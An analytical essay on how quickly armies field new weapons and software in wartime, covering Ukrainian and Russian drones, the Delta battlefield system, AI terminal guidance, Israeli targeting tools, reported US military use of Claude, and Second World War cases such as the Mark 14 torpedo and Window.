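| | Russian fibre-optic drones | Ukrainian interceptor drones |
|---|---|---|
| First use | March 2024 | February 2024 |
| Mass use | August 2024 in Kursk, other sectors by spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| Months from first to mass use | 5 in Kursk, about 12 elsewhere | About 25 |
| Enemy's early answer | A copy within a week, then nets and shotguns | Jammers and cameras from late 2024 |
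| Enemy's answer on a large scale | Ukrainian fibre-optic drones, mid-2025 | Jet-powered drones, summer 2026 |

### What the quoted speeds measure

Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones at the American think tank CNA, estimated in the summer of 2025 that the two sides developed new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought a few months was typical but a few weeks was possible, for example when the Russians experimented with frequencies. Both estimates appear in an article by the journalist David Axe for CEPA.

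The Strategist reports that new battlefield technologies lasted about seven months in service in 2022, five or six months in 2023, three or four months in 2024 and only four to six weeks by early 2025. The figures apparently come from Lyuba Shipovich, head of the volunteer organisation Dignitas Ukraine.

Bendett estimated how often new versions appear, while Shipovich's series concerns how long a version stays useful. Neither figure measures the time from a first prototype to mass use. Both are expert estimates without a published method or a list of the technologies they cover. They can hardly apply to whole drones, because Ukrainian soldiers were still flying Mavics in 2025 and radio-controlled FPV drones remain in use. The changes that take weeks are mostly to radios, software, cameras and tactics. Makers of Ukraine's long-range drones, which are more complex, need four to six weeks for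 a major modification, according to Molloy.

When a new technology is useful for only a short time, distributing it quickly matters more. Suppose an army needs four weeks from the first use of a new radio setting to get it to all its units. If the enemy can counter the setting seven months (about 30 weeks) after its first use, the last units benefit for about 26 weeks. If the enemy can counter it after five weeks, those units benefit for only one week.

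Fighting in the autumn of 2025 fits the shorter estimates. From October, Russian vehicles advanced under fog that blinded ordinary drone cameras, and early in November they broke into the area around the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine then fitted thermal cameras to a large share of its small drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the month, though other causes may have contributed to that fall. The thermal cameras already existed, and Ukrainian units already knew how to fly the drones that carried them.

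Axe concludes that technology and tactics change 12 times faster in Ukraine than in the United States, where he puts the development cycle at three or four years. His example is the heavy bomber drone, which Ukraine developed in the spring of 2022 and the US Army was only beginning to buy nearly four years later. The Army was slow, but Axe is comparing how long the United States takes to field new technology with how long Ukraine takes to update what it already uses. A fairer comparison would use the roughly two years Ukraine took to field interceptors on a large scale.

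In *Winning Time* (2026), Oleksiy Honcharuk, who advised the first commander of Ukraine's drone service, proposes a different measure, the time between a new capability reaching the front and the enemy having a working countermeasure. This is closer to what a commander wants to know, but the result depends heavily on the dates chosen. For interceptors, the time until jet drones arrived in large numbers is 28 months counting from the interceptors' first kill, but about three months counting from their mass use.

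### How many drones Ukraine makes

Production grew even faster than the technology changed. Sources disagree on the exact figures for FPV drones, partly because some count actual production and others count factory capacity.

| Year | Ukrainian FPV drones | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | Just Security |
| 2024 | Over 2 million | Kostiuk and colleagues |
| 2025 | About 3 million | Just Security |
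| 2025 | 4.5 million | Molloy |

The number of FPV drones thus rose at least 400-fold between 2022 and 2024. The lower figure for 2025 fits better with Molloy's own estimate that Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month, or about 2.4 million a year. For 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* quotes an estimate by Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, that Ukraine made 8–9 million FPV drones. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that in July Zelensky put production of all drones at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million.

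According to official figures from October 2026, the defence ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) misstates the increase in its headline. Deliveries rose by almost 270 per cent, and the figure covers one agency's deliveries, not total production. Orders also grew faster than deliveries, so some of the growth had yet to reach the troops.

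### Who buys, builds and approves drones

Early in the war, Ukrainian units and volunteers bought much of their own equipment, so they didn't have to wait for a central requirement and budget. Charities such as Come Back Alive and the Prytula Foundation raised money for equipment, and volunteer groups helped train hundreds of thousands of people. Many units also have workshops. In one Azov Brigade workshop, an engineer used 3D printers and soldering irons to prepare fibre-optic drones, while the brigade worked closely with the manufacturers. Some brigades rebuild up to half of the drones they receive, which American and European contracts would rarely allow without the manufacturer's approval.

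The government later built institutions around these habits. The Ministry of Digital Transformation created Brave1, the first point of contact for more than 2,000 start-ups and small firms, so a company with a promising drone does not have to work out for itself which office might want it. The agency gives grants, finds investors, helps with the codes NATO uses to catalogue equipment, and connects inventors with the state's procurement lists.

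The state buys most drones from private firms instead of making them. More than 500 companies compete, about 40 to 50 lead the market, and none has a guaranteed contract. According to Just Security, Ukraine certifies new equipment in weeks, while the European Union can take years. Units can now order equipment through an online marketplace. Pilots earn points for the targets they destroy, with more points for an enemy drone pilot. Headquarters can also use the points to see which units are most effective. Blackett's analysts had to assemble this sort of pooled data from individual attack reports.

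These arrangements shortened the same delays as OSRD had in the Second World War, but they relied much more on users. OSRD sent scientists to the front to explain new devices, while many of the people modifying drones in Ukraine already work at the front.

### What stayed slow

Ukrainian bureaucracy could still delay a simple product. Dignitas designed a mobile workshop for repairing drones early in 2023, but troops went without it for the nine months it took to certify. Shipovich said her organisation had written the certification criteria itself. At that time, a new battlefield technology lasted only five or six months, although a workshop goes out of date more slowly than a radio.

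Ukraine has also remained short of money. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that the government can afford only about a third of what the country's defence industry could produce. OSRD ran out of physicists before it ran out of money, whereas some Ukrainian factories have stood partly idle. Irregular orders and foreign aid make it hard for manufacturers to plan, and units sometimes wait months for equipment that is out of date when it arrives.

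Trained people are also scarce. Kostiuk and colleagues call early training Ukraine's most important lesson, because "the training cycles cannot be shortened". That fits what happened with fibre-optic drones, which most units could not use well a year after Ukrainians copied the idea. More than 120,000 IT and engineering professionals have left the country since 2022, and one large defence company in Kyiv has over 700 unfilled technical jobs.

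Letting every unit choose its own equipment helped small numbers of drones arrive quickly, but it also created what Ukrainians call a "zoo" of incompatible models. Large numbers of drones became harder to support because different models need different parts, batteries and training. Manufacturers have begun to standardise.

Chinese parts are another weakness. Almost 89 per cent of Ukrainian drone producers depend on them, according to Just Security. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* reports that reliance on Chinese components fell from nearly total in the first year to around 38 per cent by 2025. The two figures probably measure different things, since a firm that buys only its motors from China still depends on Chinese parts.

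In *Залізо, ротори й кабінетна глухота* (2026), Shulman argues that Ukraine's political and former military leaders also failed to respond to warnings. He writes that military analysts sent closed notes to the responsible agencies in May 2023, more than three years before jet-powered Shaheds arrived in large numbers. Frontline units cannot build a national defence against a weapon that has yet to appear, although they can correct faults they see every day.

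### How Russia adapted

Russia copied the basic FPV drone after Ukraine had shown its value, and then increased production. It is also developing its own heavy bomber drones and trying to reproduce Ukraine's system of points and battlefield data. Copying spared Russia some of the trial and error of finding out what worked.

Russia led in other areas. It was the first to use fibre-optic drones at scale and to launch jet-powered Shaheds in large numbers. Its forces also use a fixed-wing drone, the Molniya, to carry a smaller FPV drone towards the front and release it there. Volunteers developed the fibre-optic drones, so it is hard to explain their success by central planning alone. Russian military bloggers had been demanding a breakthrough since 2023, and Chadaev's group produced one while many engineers on both sides focused on terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last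 stretch to its target.

Central control has helped most with long-range drones. Russia bought Shaheds from Iran in 2022, along with the technology to make them, and concentrated production at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. By September 2025 it could make up to 2,700 a month, according to Ukrainian intelligence. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* points out that Ukraine had no single long-range programme and lagged at first. Ukraine's many separate projects later caught up in volume, and launches rose from 110 in January 2024 to 7,000 by March 2026.

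Russia can also scale up a design quickly once it has chosen one, as it has with jet drones. On 16 November 2026 the Ukrainian prime minister said that Russia might launch as many as 6,500 that month (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). At the late-November rate, Russia would launch about 4,750 in a full month, which is below the forecast but still nearly double the September total. Zelensky has also cited captured documents showing that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, a claim that comes from one side's intelligence service (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

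Large-scale production left Russian forces at the front dependent on their suppliers. Russia had invested heavily in fibre-optic drones, and then the price of a 50-kilometre spool of cable rose from about $300 to $2,500, several times the price of a complete radio-controlled FPV drone. Ukraine relies less on fibre-optic cable, though both countries buy most of theirs from China. Russian units also lost nearly all access to Starlink, the American satellite internet service that Ukrainian drone crews use.

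### A separate service for drones

Both countries have also created a separate drone service. Most of the senior Ukrainian officers whom Honcharuk knew opposed the idea in late 2023. They argued that the army, navy and air force each have their own domain, while drones operate on land, at sea and in the air. The supporters were mostly newcomers from civilian life, who were used to experimenting constantly and improving a weapon while using it. Ukraine created the Unmanned Systems Forces anyway in February 2024.

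Honcharuk says that the new service has about 2.5 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel and caused roughly a third of Russia's losses in the past year. That is about 13 times its share of the force. However, he helped to build one of its brigades, so he has a reason to present it well. The service may also have attracted the best pilots and equipment, and it depends on infantry to hold the line in front of it. The figures are good evidence that its units are effective, but they do not show that the same people would have achieved less in ordinary brigades.

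Russia's experience suggests that a separate drone service can do harm. According to Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, Russia's own Unmanned Systems Forces took over drone units from ordinary brigades, which left those brigades with fewer drones and pilots for attack and defence. Russia also expanded Rubicon, its best drone unit, by lowering entry standards. A plan to recruit students reached only 16 per cent of its target in four months, because educated young Russians feared the army would send them into infantry assaults.

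Putiata is fighting the Russians and may exaggerate their problems. But the American analyst Rob Lee agrees that mistakes in expanding Russia's drone forces helped Ukraine regain its advantage in 2026, after Russia had narrowed the gap in 2025. If Putiata is right, the damage in Russia came from taking drones away from the brigades that needed them. A country can create a separate drone service without doing that, as Ukraine did when it kept drone companies inside its brigades.

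## How fast have armies at war fielded software and AI?

Armies at war have updated software within days or weeks, but new software systems have taken years to reach most units. Ukraine's Delta, which gives commanders a shared digital map of the battlefield, took about six years to go from first version to wide use. Terminal guidance for drones spread faster, in roughly one to two years. Israel and the United States went to war with AI tools they had already fielded, so their cases mostly show how quickly an army can expand its use of existing software.

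### Copying is quick, but learning is slow

A factory has to build every drone, but programmers can copy a finished program to any number of tablets at almost no cost and send out updates over a network. If a factory can make 5,000 devices a month, it would need 40 months to supply 200,000 soldiers. If the soldiers already had suitable phones, an app that did the same job could reach them within a day.

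Soldiers would still have to learn to use the program. If 20 travelling teams each taught 50 soldiers a week, training all 200,000 would take 200 weeks, or nearly four years. Soldiers also teach one another, so a real army would need less time. But it would also have to collect data, secure the network, connect the program to its radios and weapons, and persuade commanders to trust what they see on the screen.

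Armies can skip some of this work by using commercial software. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a first phase of AI use in Ukraine, from early 2022 to late 2023, that relied on existing civilian products. The American firm Palantir supplied data-analysis software for free, and more than 1,500 Ukrainian officials used facial recognition from another American company, Clearview AI. AI models trained specially for drones came in a second phase, which began in 2024.

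Armies at war can be slow to field even simple software. Ukraine's armed forces began replacing paper personnel logs with a system called Impulse only in autumn 2025, about three and a half years into the full-scale war, according to ArmyInform's *Ministry of Defence presented a detailed status of defence digital transformation* (2025). A personnel database requires no new technology, so the delay must have had another cause, such as the army's priorities or the work of changing its procedures.

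### Delta before and after the invasion

Delta grew out of Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who began flying reconnaissance drones around the time of Ukraine's 2014 revolution. Some of them joined the army and built the first version there, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*. That version was just a digital map of enemy positions in the Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014. The military later disbanded the volunteers' army unit, and in 2021 the Defence Ministry opened an innovation centre that continued the work.

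| Date | Step | Months since the 2022 invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Work on Delta begins | – |
| August 2022 | Delta comes into wide use | 6 |
| February 2023 | Government approves Delta for the defence forces | 12 |
| August 2024 | Defence sector officially adopts it | 30 |
| August 2025 | Defence minister orders its use at every level | 42 |
| December 2025 | Delta has more than 200,000 users | 46 |

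Delta took about six years to come into wide use, counting from 2016, but only six months counting from the invasion. The order to use it at every level came three years later. Ukraine was already at war in the Donbas from 2016 until the invasion, so being at war was not enough to get Delta adopted. Russia's attack on Kyiv made the need much more urgent, and by then the developers had a working system.

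Updates to Delta came much faster. Its lead developer, Artem Martynenko, counted over 30 releases in 2022, or about one every 12 days, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The team added more than 40 features that year. One application lets drone crews book flights in a shared timetable so that they do not jam each other or compete for the same radio frequency. Others stream live video and help troops avoid shooting down their own drones.

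One of the shortest fielding times claimed for Delta is also for an update. Ukrinform's *Ukraine deploys unified drone command system in just two months* describes the early-2026 introduction of Mission Control, a module for managing drone flights. It replaced two paper reports that had taken several hours to complete and send. But CSIS had already described an application of the same name, the shared timetable, which crews were using to plan about 106,000 missions a month by 2024. The two months were therefore the time needed to extend an existing tool across the army.

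Connecting Delta to other countries' systems took longer. At a NATO exercise in 2019, its developers tested it against one technical standard in one area of work. By the 2024 exercise, they were testing it against five standards in 13 areas, and Delta could send the positions of friendly forces to the fire-control system of Polish howitzers. Each new connection requires agreeing on data formats and access rights with whoever runs the other system.

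After Delta's official approval, many artillery units still preferred Kropyva, another Ukrainian mapping program, which shared data with Delta but was not fully integrated with it. Janes, a defence information company, reported in 2025 that it was unclear when the armed forces would fully integrate Delta or whether it would become their main command system.

### How many people use Delta, and what for

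Late in 2024, Delta's developers were still aiming for 100,000 users. A year later it had more than 200,000, although the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *DELTA reaches over 200,000 registered users, Minister Shmyhal reports* counts registered users, some of whom may seldom log in. That was about a fifth as many as Army+, the military's app for personnel requests, which nearly a million service members had joined. Most soldiers may not need their own Delta account, since a platoon can share one map.

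Supporting Delta takes thousands of people, even though copying the software may cost almost nothing. Mobile training teams travel between units to keep users' skills up to date, and the ministry has been building a network of more than 7,000 "digital officers" to help units adopt its software.

The number of strikes recorded in Delta has risen even faster than the number of users. Officials reported over 2,000 targets a day in August 2025 and 2,700 in December. Monthly confirmed drone strikes then almost doubled, from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*.

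These figures are good evidence that units use the system, but much weaker evidence that it makes them more effective. Ukraine was also supplying its troops with far more drones in 2026. Drone crews earn points for confirmed strikes, so they have a strong reason to record each one. The total also includes hits on shelters and small drones as well as soldiers and vehicles. A deputy defence minister said Delta had cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours or days to minutes. That is a more useful measure, but the claim comes from the ministry that runs the system.

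Delta also collects so much data that Ukraine uses AI to help review it. By mid-2026 troops were adding more than 8 million objects a month to the map, and Delta carried over 75,000 video streams a day, far more than people could watch closely. An AI platform called Avengers scans the video for Russian equipment. The ministry reported in September 2024 that Avengers was finding about 12,000 items a week.

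Officials often say that Avengers works in about two seconds with a success rate of 70 per cent, but accounts differ on what the percentage means. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) calls it accuracy, while Scroll.media quotes a minister saying that the AI identifies 70 per cent of the targets in the video. If the minister is right, the software finds 70 of every 100 visible vehicles, but it might also raise 200 false alarms. If instead 70 per cent of its alerts are correct, it could still be missing most of the vehicles. A commander would need to know both rates to decide how far to trust the software.

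### How Delta failed

Delta keeps its data on cloud servers abroad because Russian missiles cannot reach the servers there. Ukraine's government allowed this only in February 2023, as The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to introduce Delta situational awareness system for military* (2023) reported. Because Delta uses the cloud, soldiers also need an internet connection. Starlink has largely provided one at the front, but it leaves Ukraine dependent on a foreign company.

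When a network has many users, an enemy can try to deceive any of them. In August 2022 Russian hackers copied Delta's login page and obtained the data of one person who used the copy. In December they used a hacked Defence Ministry address to send users malware disguised as a security update. *Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers*, in The Record, reports that they gained only limited access. The Record corrected its earlier statement that they had breached the software itself. Many soldiers run Delta on their own phones, so the developers had to build a secure area for military apps on those phones. Using that area was still voluntary in 2024.

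The most serious setback came from Ukraine's own command. Soldiers speaking anonymously said that after the armed forces changed leadership early in 2024, an order banned using Delta with systems developed by two specialist IT units. The leadership withdrew the ban after complaints, but then moved to disband one of the units and shrink the other, according to the technology site ITC.ua. An early transfer order assigned a person without a driving licence to drive an infantry fighting vehicle, but it was later withdrawn as a mistake. The remaining developers had too few staff to support new units that wanted to connect, so they had to turn them away.

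These soldiers were speaking in defense of their own units, but InformNapalm, a volunteer intelligence group that knew some of them, confirmed their account. If they were right, the limit on Delta's growth in 2024 was the number of people available to maintain it. An army can slow its own software development during a war by treating programmers as spare soldiers.

The map can also mislead people who rely on it. President Zelensky said in 2025 that Delta marked places Russian troops had entered without distinguishing small reconnaissance or sabotage groups, so a brief raid could look like an occupation, according to Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds "eyes" of Ukraine's partners with phantom advances*. Zelensky had a political reason to say that Russia controlled less land than the map suggested, since foreign governments were discussing a settlement. Still, the fault he described is plausible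 for a system that records sightings, and faster updates would not correct it.

### How terminal guidance spread

A drone with terminal guidance carries a small extra computer and a camera. The pilot flies close to the target, selects it on the video and hands over control, usually for the last few hundred metres. The computer tracks the target in the video and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Simple versions follow a patch of contrast and need no training data. More advanced ones use machine learning to recognise types of object, which helps them keep tracking the target in a cluttered scene.

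Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), another Washington think tank. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* found that AI was still experimental and mostly played supporting roles. Large-scale use of machine vision on FPV drones began in 2025, according to the website Trench Art, and fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front followed in 2026. Machine vision therefore took between 10 and 21 months to go from demonstration to large-scale use on FPV drones. Russian developers tested the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with a homing system, in June 2024 and announced mass production 11 months later.

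The best-known figures on how well AI guidance works in FPV drones come from a 2025 interview with Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, published as ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. FPV pilots told him that an average pilot hit the target 15–20 per cent of the time and a highly trained one up to 70–75 per cent. With AI guidance, the rate was 80 per cent or more after about 30 minutes of training. The guidance typically covered the last 100 to 300 metres of flight, and sometimes up to 2 kilometres.

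If these rates are right, guidance helps average pilots far more than elite ones. Suppose a drone costs *C*, a pilot hits with probability *p*, and guidance raises that probability to *q*. The guidance module lowers the cost of each hit if its price is below

*C*(*q*/*p* − 1)

This table assumes a $400 drone and an 80 per cent hit rate with guidance.

| Pilot | Hit rate without guidance | Drones per hit | Highest module price that saves money |
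|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 15–20% | 5–7 | $1,200–1,733 |
| Elite | 70–75% | 1.3–1.4 | $27–57 |

Terminal guidance would save little on drones for an army full of elite pilots, but it could save a great deal for one that has lost many of its pilots or has just conscripted new ones. It may therefore speed up the slowest stage of fielding drones, which is training people to fly them. Kostiuk and colleagues concluded that this training could not be shortened. If Joshi's 30 minutes is typical, software has shortened part of it, although crews still have to learn to navigate, handle explosives and avoid detection.

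Joshi's figures are estimates from conversations, and he attributes the 80 per cent to companies and other groups building the systems, which have a reason to quote their best results. The rates may also be measured from different stages of a drone's flight. If the 80 per cent counts only drones that got close enough to lock on, and 60 per cent of drones get that close, the overall rate is 48 per cent. That would still be more than twice an average pilot's rate, but clearly below an elite pilot's.

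Reliable figures for the share of drones with terminal guidance are hard to find, even for 2026. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision, and that over 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have this technology, so some evidently still lack it. The number of companies is a poor guide to the number of drones equipped, because one large manufacturer could equip more than a hundred small ones.

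Part of the delay comes from hardware. The code is easy to copy, but each drone needs its own camera and computer, and engineers have to tune the system to a particular airframe, so soldiers at the front cannot move a module from one model to another. Because Ukraine uses so many incompatible drones, engineers have to repeat the tuning for different models.

AI guidance also competes with fibre-optic cable as a way to counter jamming. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. According to Trench Art, AI has largely solved the jamming problem, but a service that relied on AI for this would have had less reason to switch to cables. A drone can use both, so the National Guard's figure does not show how many of its drones carry AI.

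### Data and trust

War gives AI developers a large store of video showing real enemy equipment in real conditions, which is hard to collect in peacetime. The drone expert David Hambling told Forces News that by 2024 Ukraine's whole archive of drone footage amounted to 228 years of video, or about two million hours. He thinks Russia is at a disadvantage because it lacks a similar cloud archive. Ukraine began keeping all of Delta's data as a way to follow the battle, but the practice may turn out to be one of its main advantages in AI.

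More data has not led soldiers to hand whole missions over to software. The Ukrainian company Swarmer used data from more than 82,000 combat missions to train software that coordinates groups of drones, but units usually fly only three to eight drones at a time with it. Soldiers at the front told Kostiuk and colleagues that they remained cautious because radio links fail and the equipment makes each drone more expensive. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI systems typically did not find, choose and attack targets entirely on their own. In 2026, a National Guard programmer called the technology "task-level autonomy", according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

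This division of labour probably helped the technology spread. A pilot can try terminal guidance on one attack and go back to manual control on the next if it doesn't work. An army would need much more evidence before it could trust software to choose targets over a wide area.

### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Israel had AI systems for finding targets before its war with Hamas began in October 2023. One, Habsora ("the Gospel"), recommends buildings and other sites to attack, and another, Lavender, marks people as suspected militants. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, writes that such tools raised the number of targets Israel identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, gave the same two figures before the war, when describing an 11-day campaign in May 2021.

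The faster rate was therefore available more than two years before the 2023 war. The war brought a far larger bombing campaign that could use the targets. It also changed how officers used the tools, according to Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine in 2024. They said the army approved broad use of Lavender's lists early in the war, although a check had found errors in about 10 per cent of cases. They also said officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

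Even a low error rate matters more when targets are found faster. Suppose human analysts find 50 targets a year and get 10 per cent of them wrong. A system that finds 100 a day and gets 5 per cent wrong would raise the number of wrong targets from five a year to five a day. Reviewers could catch some of them, but only if the number of reviewers grew with the number of targets.

Civilian deaths could also rise even if every target were correctly identified. The laws of war require commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each attack. Suppose each strike is expected to kill one civilian and commanders judge this proportionate. Fifty strikes would then kill about 50 civilians, and 3,000 would kill about 3,000, although each strike passed the same test. Sullivan argues that AI can greatly increase the total harm in this way without breaking the legal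 standard, because the standard applies to each strike separately.

### Claude and the war with Iran

The US military reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, as it began operations against Iran at the end of February 2026. Less than a day earlier, on 27 February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company limited military use of its model.

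Claude was already a commercial product. In mid-2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Claude's maker, Anthropic, and with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Buying from four competing companies resembles OSRD's practice of funding several solutions at once, but the United States did it before the war with Iran. The reported use in combat came about eight months after the contracts, which is very short by the standards of American weapons programmes, and almost all of that time was peacetime.

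The war therefore did little to shorten the fielding lag in this case. It gave staff a reason to use Claude in a real operation, and they reportedly kept using it during a dispute with its maker, which suggests that they already depended on it. But reported use alone doesn't establish which decisions Claude influenced, how carefully people checked its answers or whether the operation would have gone differently without it.

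### Why speed is easier to see than results

Governments and companies often announce contracts, releases and user numbers, so outsiders can estimate how quickly software spreads. To judge whether the software works, they would need to know what it recommended, what was actually at the location and who died there. Armies usually classify the recommendations, and fighting often prevents outsiders from visiting the site. In the United States, the government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep such evidence out of court.

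Armies may not know how accurate their AI systems are. Sullivan cites military researchers who found that misidentification caused about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012, and that confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects, was a recurring problem. Officers also have reasons to record an uncertain strike as a success. If an army trains or scores an AI system on those records, the system's measured accuracy will partly reflect the same mistakes.

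A fair test would also compare the systems with people doing the same job, since human analysts make errors too. Coastal Command's scientists faced a similar problem in the Second World War, when aircrews insisted their depth charges were landing close to the U-boats but photographs proved them wrong. Investigators could use Delta's stored video for the same kind of check in Ukraine. For Gaza and Iran, they would need a sample of the systems' recommendations, including those officers rejected, and independent evidence of what was at each location.

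## When has war failed to speed things up?

War fails to speed up the fielding of new technology when officials disbelieve reports from the front, when the people who control the money feel no danger, or when a weapon needs more time and factories than the country has left. These failures are easy to overlook because people mostly remember the technologies that arrived in time.

Suppose a country at war starts 100 projects and 20 of them reach the troops soon enough to matter. If historians later describe 15 of the successes and only two of the failures, the success rate will look like 88 per cent instead of 20. The average time to finish a project is also misleading, because it omits slow projects cancelled when the war ends. If three projects would take 12, 24 and 60 months but the war ends after 36, the government will probably cancel the third. The two finished projects took 18 months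 on average, but all three would have averaged 32.

Scholars have made the problem worse by mostly studying changes that worked. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, knew of only two published studies in political science with a theory of how innovation does harm. He also notes that Rosen searched extensively for a clear case of bad innovation in the American military and reported finding none. The cases below have the opposite bias, since all of them went wrong in some way. They can help explain why war fails to speed things up, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

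### A torpedo that did not explode

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which had three serious faults. The Navy took about 21 months of war to correct them, according to Matthews's *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (2011).

| Fault | Evidence that settled it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | Shots through a net, June 1942 | Crews told to allow for the error, August 1942 |
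| Magnetic exploder went off too early | Captains' reports and decoded Japanese messages | Pacific Fleet switched it off, June 1943 |
| Firing pin jammed in a square hit | Shots at a cliff and drops onto steel, summer 1943 | Lighter pins, from 30 September 1943 |

The Navy could have found all three faults in peacetime. *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the history of the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons office, describes how the tests missed them. The magnetic exploder was a secret device meant to detect a ship's magnetic field and explode beneath its unarmoured bottom. In May 1926 it sank an old submarine at the first attempt, and the Navy never repeated that live test before the war. To save expensive torpedoes, crews practised with dummy warheads and set them to pass under the target, but nobody measured how far under they went. The instrument that recorded depth in trials was placed where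 it misread the water pressure. The torpedo's own depth control was also badly placed, and its error matched the instrument's, so the trials did not reveal the fault.

There had also been warnings. In 1938 half of one destroyer command's practice torpedoes failed, and many came up with mud on their noses from hitting the seabed 90 feet down. The Bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance. A year later a physicist found four causes of early explosions and reported that the engineers were not testing the exploder properly.

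When the war began, the Bureau at first blamed the submarine captains. On 24 December 1941, USS *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and missed with all of them, according to Cox's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (2017). In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines from Australia, ran his own test of how deep the torpedoes ran by firing them through a fishing net hung in a bay and measuring the depth of the holes. The Bureau rejected his results on technical grounds, so he repeated the test. The Bureau confirmed the fault on 1 August, by which point Pacific submarines had fired over 800 torpedoes, about a year's production at the time.

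Each fault made the next one harder to see, because a torpedo that passes beneath a ship cannot reveal a bad firing pin. Suppose a well-aimed torpedo has a 40 per cent chance of running shallow enough to hit. The 40 per cent is invented, but captains believed that about 10 per cent of torpedoes exploded early, and seven of ten warheads in the drop tests failed to go off. The chance of sinking the ship with a square hit is then

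0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

Correcting the depth raises the share of torpedoes that work to 27 per cent, and also switching off the magnetic exploder raises it to 30. Only a new firing pin brings it close to 100. After the first two repairs, most torpedoes would still have failed, so even a captain who aimed perfectly would have had reason to distrust them.

The Bureau also had poor evidence. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported only nine failed contact exploders among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. Some captains claimed hits with over 60 per cent of their torpedoes, and others with under 10 per cent, which suggested human error. Cox writes that captains who had switched off the magnetic exploder without permission exaggerated the size of their targets in their reports to explain why they were using so many torpedoes.

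The decisive tests were quick, so most of the 21 months passed before anyone ran them. Lockwood had confirmed the depth fault six weeks after he began testing. On 24 July 1943 USS *Tinosa* hit a stationary Japanese tanker with one dud after another. Lockwood's staff then fired torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff, dropped warheads from 90 feet and found the jammed pin. According to the Naval Submarine League, an American association, a submarine sailed with 20 corrected torpedoes on 30 September, less than ten weeks after the attack on the tanker.

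The torpedoes' faults also weaken one of Rosen's examples. He credits younger, more aggressive captains with much of the improvement in the submarine campaign, but the Navy had dismissed some of their predecessors for failures that bad torpedoes helped to cause. The younger captains may have been better, but many also had working torpedoes.

War sped up one of the Bureau's other torpedoes and delayed another. The first was the Mark 18, an electric torpedo copied from a captured German one. Westinghouse got the job in March 1942, delivered test models within four months and had the weapon in service by May 1943. The Bureau had worked on electric torpedoes from 1915 to 1931 without fielding any. The attack on Pearl Harbor delayed a more advanced torpedo that carried its oxygen in hydrogen peroxide. In tests it had run 16,500 yards at 46 knots, compared with 4,500 yards for the Mark 14 at the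 same speed. The Navy had finished six experimental models, but its torpedo station was too busy making existing types to start building the new one until the spring of 1943. No crew used it in combat before Japan surrendered.

Japan developed a fast, long-range torpedo in peacetime, finishing in 1935, and tested it by firing live torpedoes at real ships. The torpedo was more reliable than its American counterparts.

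### Why Britain waited to use Window

Window was the code name for metallised paper strips that bombers dropped to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. A strip reflects radio waves best when it is half a wavelength long. The German radar that directed guns and night fighters used a wavelength of 53.5 centimetres, so the British wanted strips about 27 centimetres long.

The British tested Window successfully early in 1942, and the chiefs of staff approved it that April. They then withdrew permission because German bombers might copy the idea and blind Britain's own night fighters. In November another meeting postponed its use, although British intelligence had just concluded that the Germans already understood the principle. A conference in April 1943 heard that the strips in production were too few and the wrong size, but still recommended using Window from May. The chiefs of staff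 then wanted to wait until after the invasion of Sicily. Bomber Command finally used Window over Hamburg on 24 July 1943, about 15 months after the first approval.

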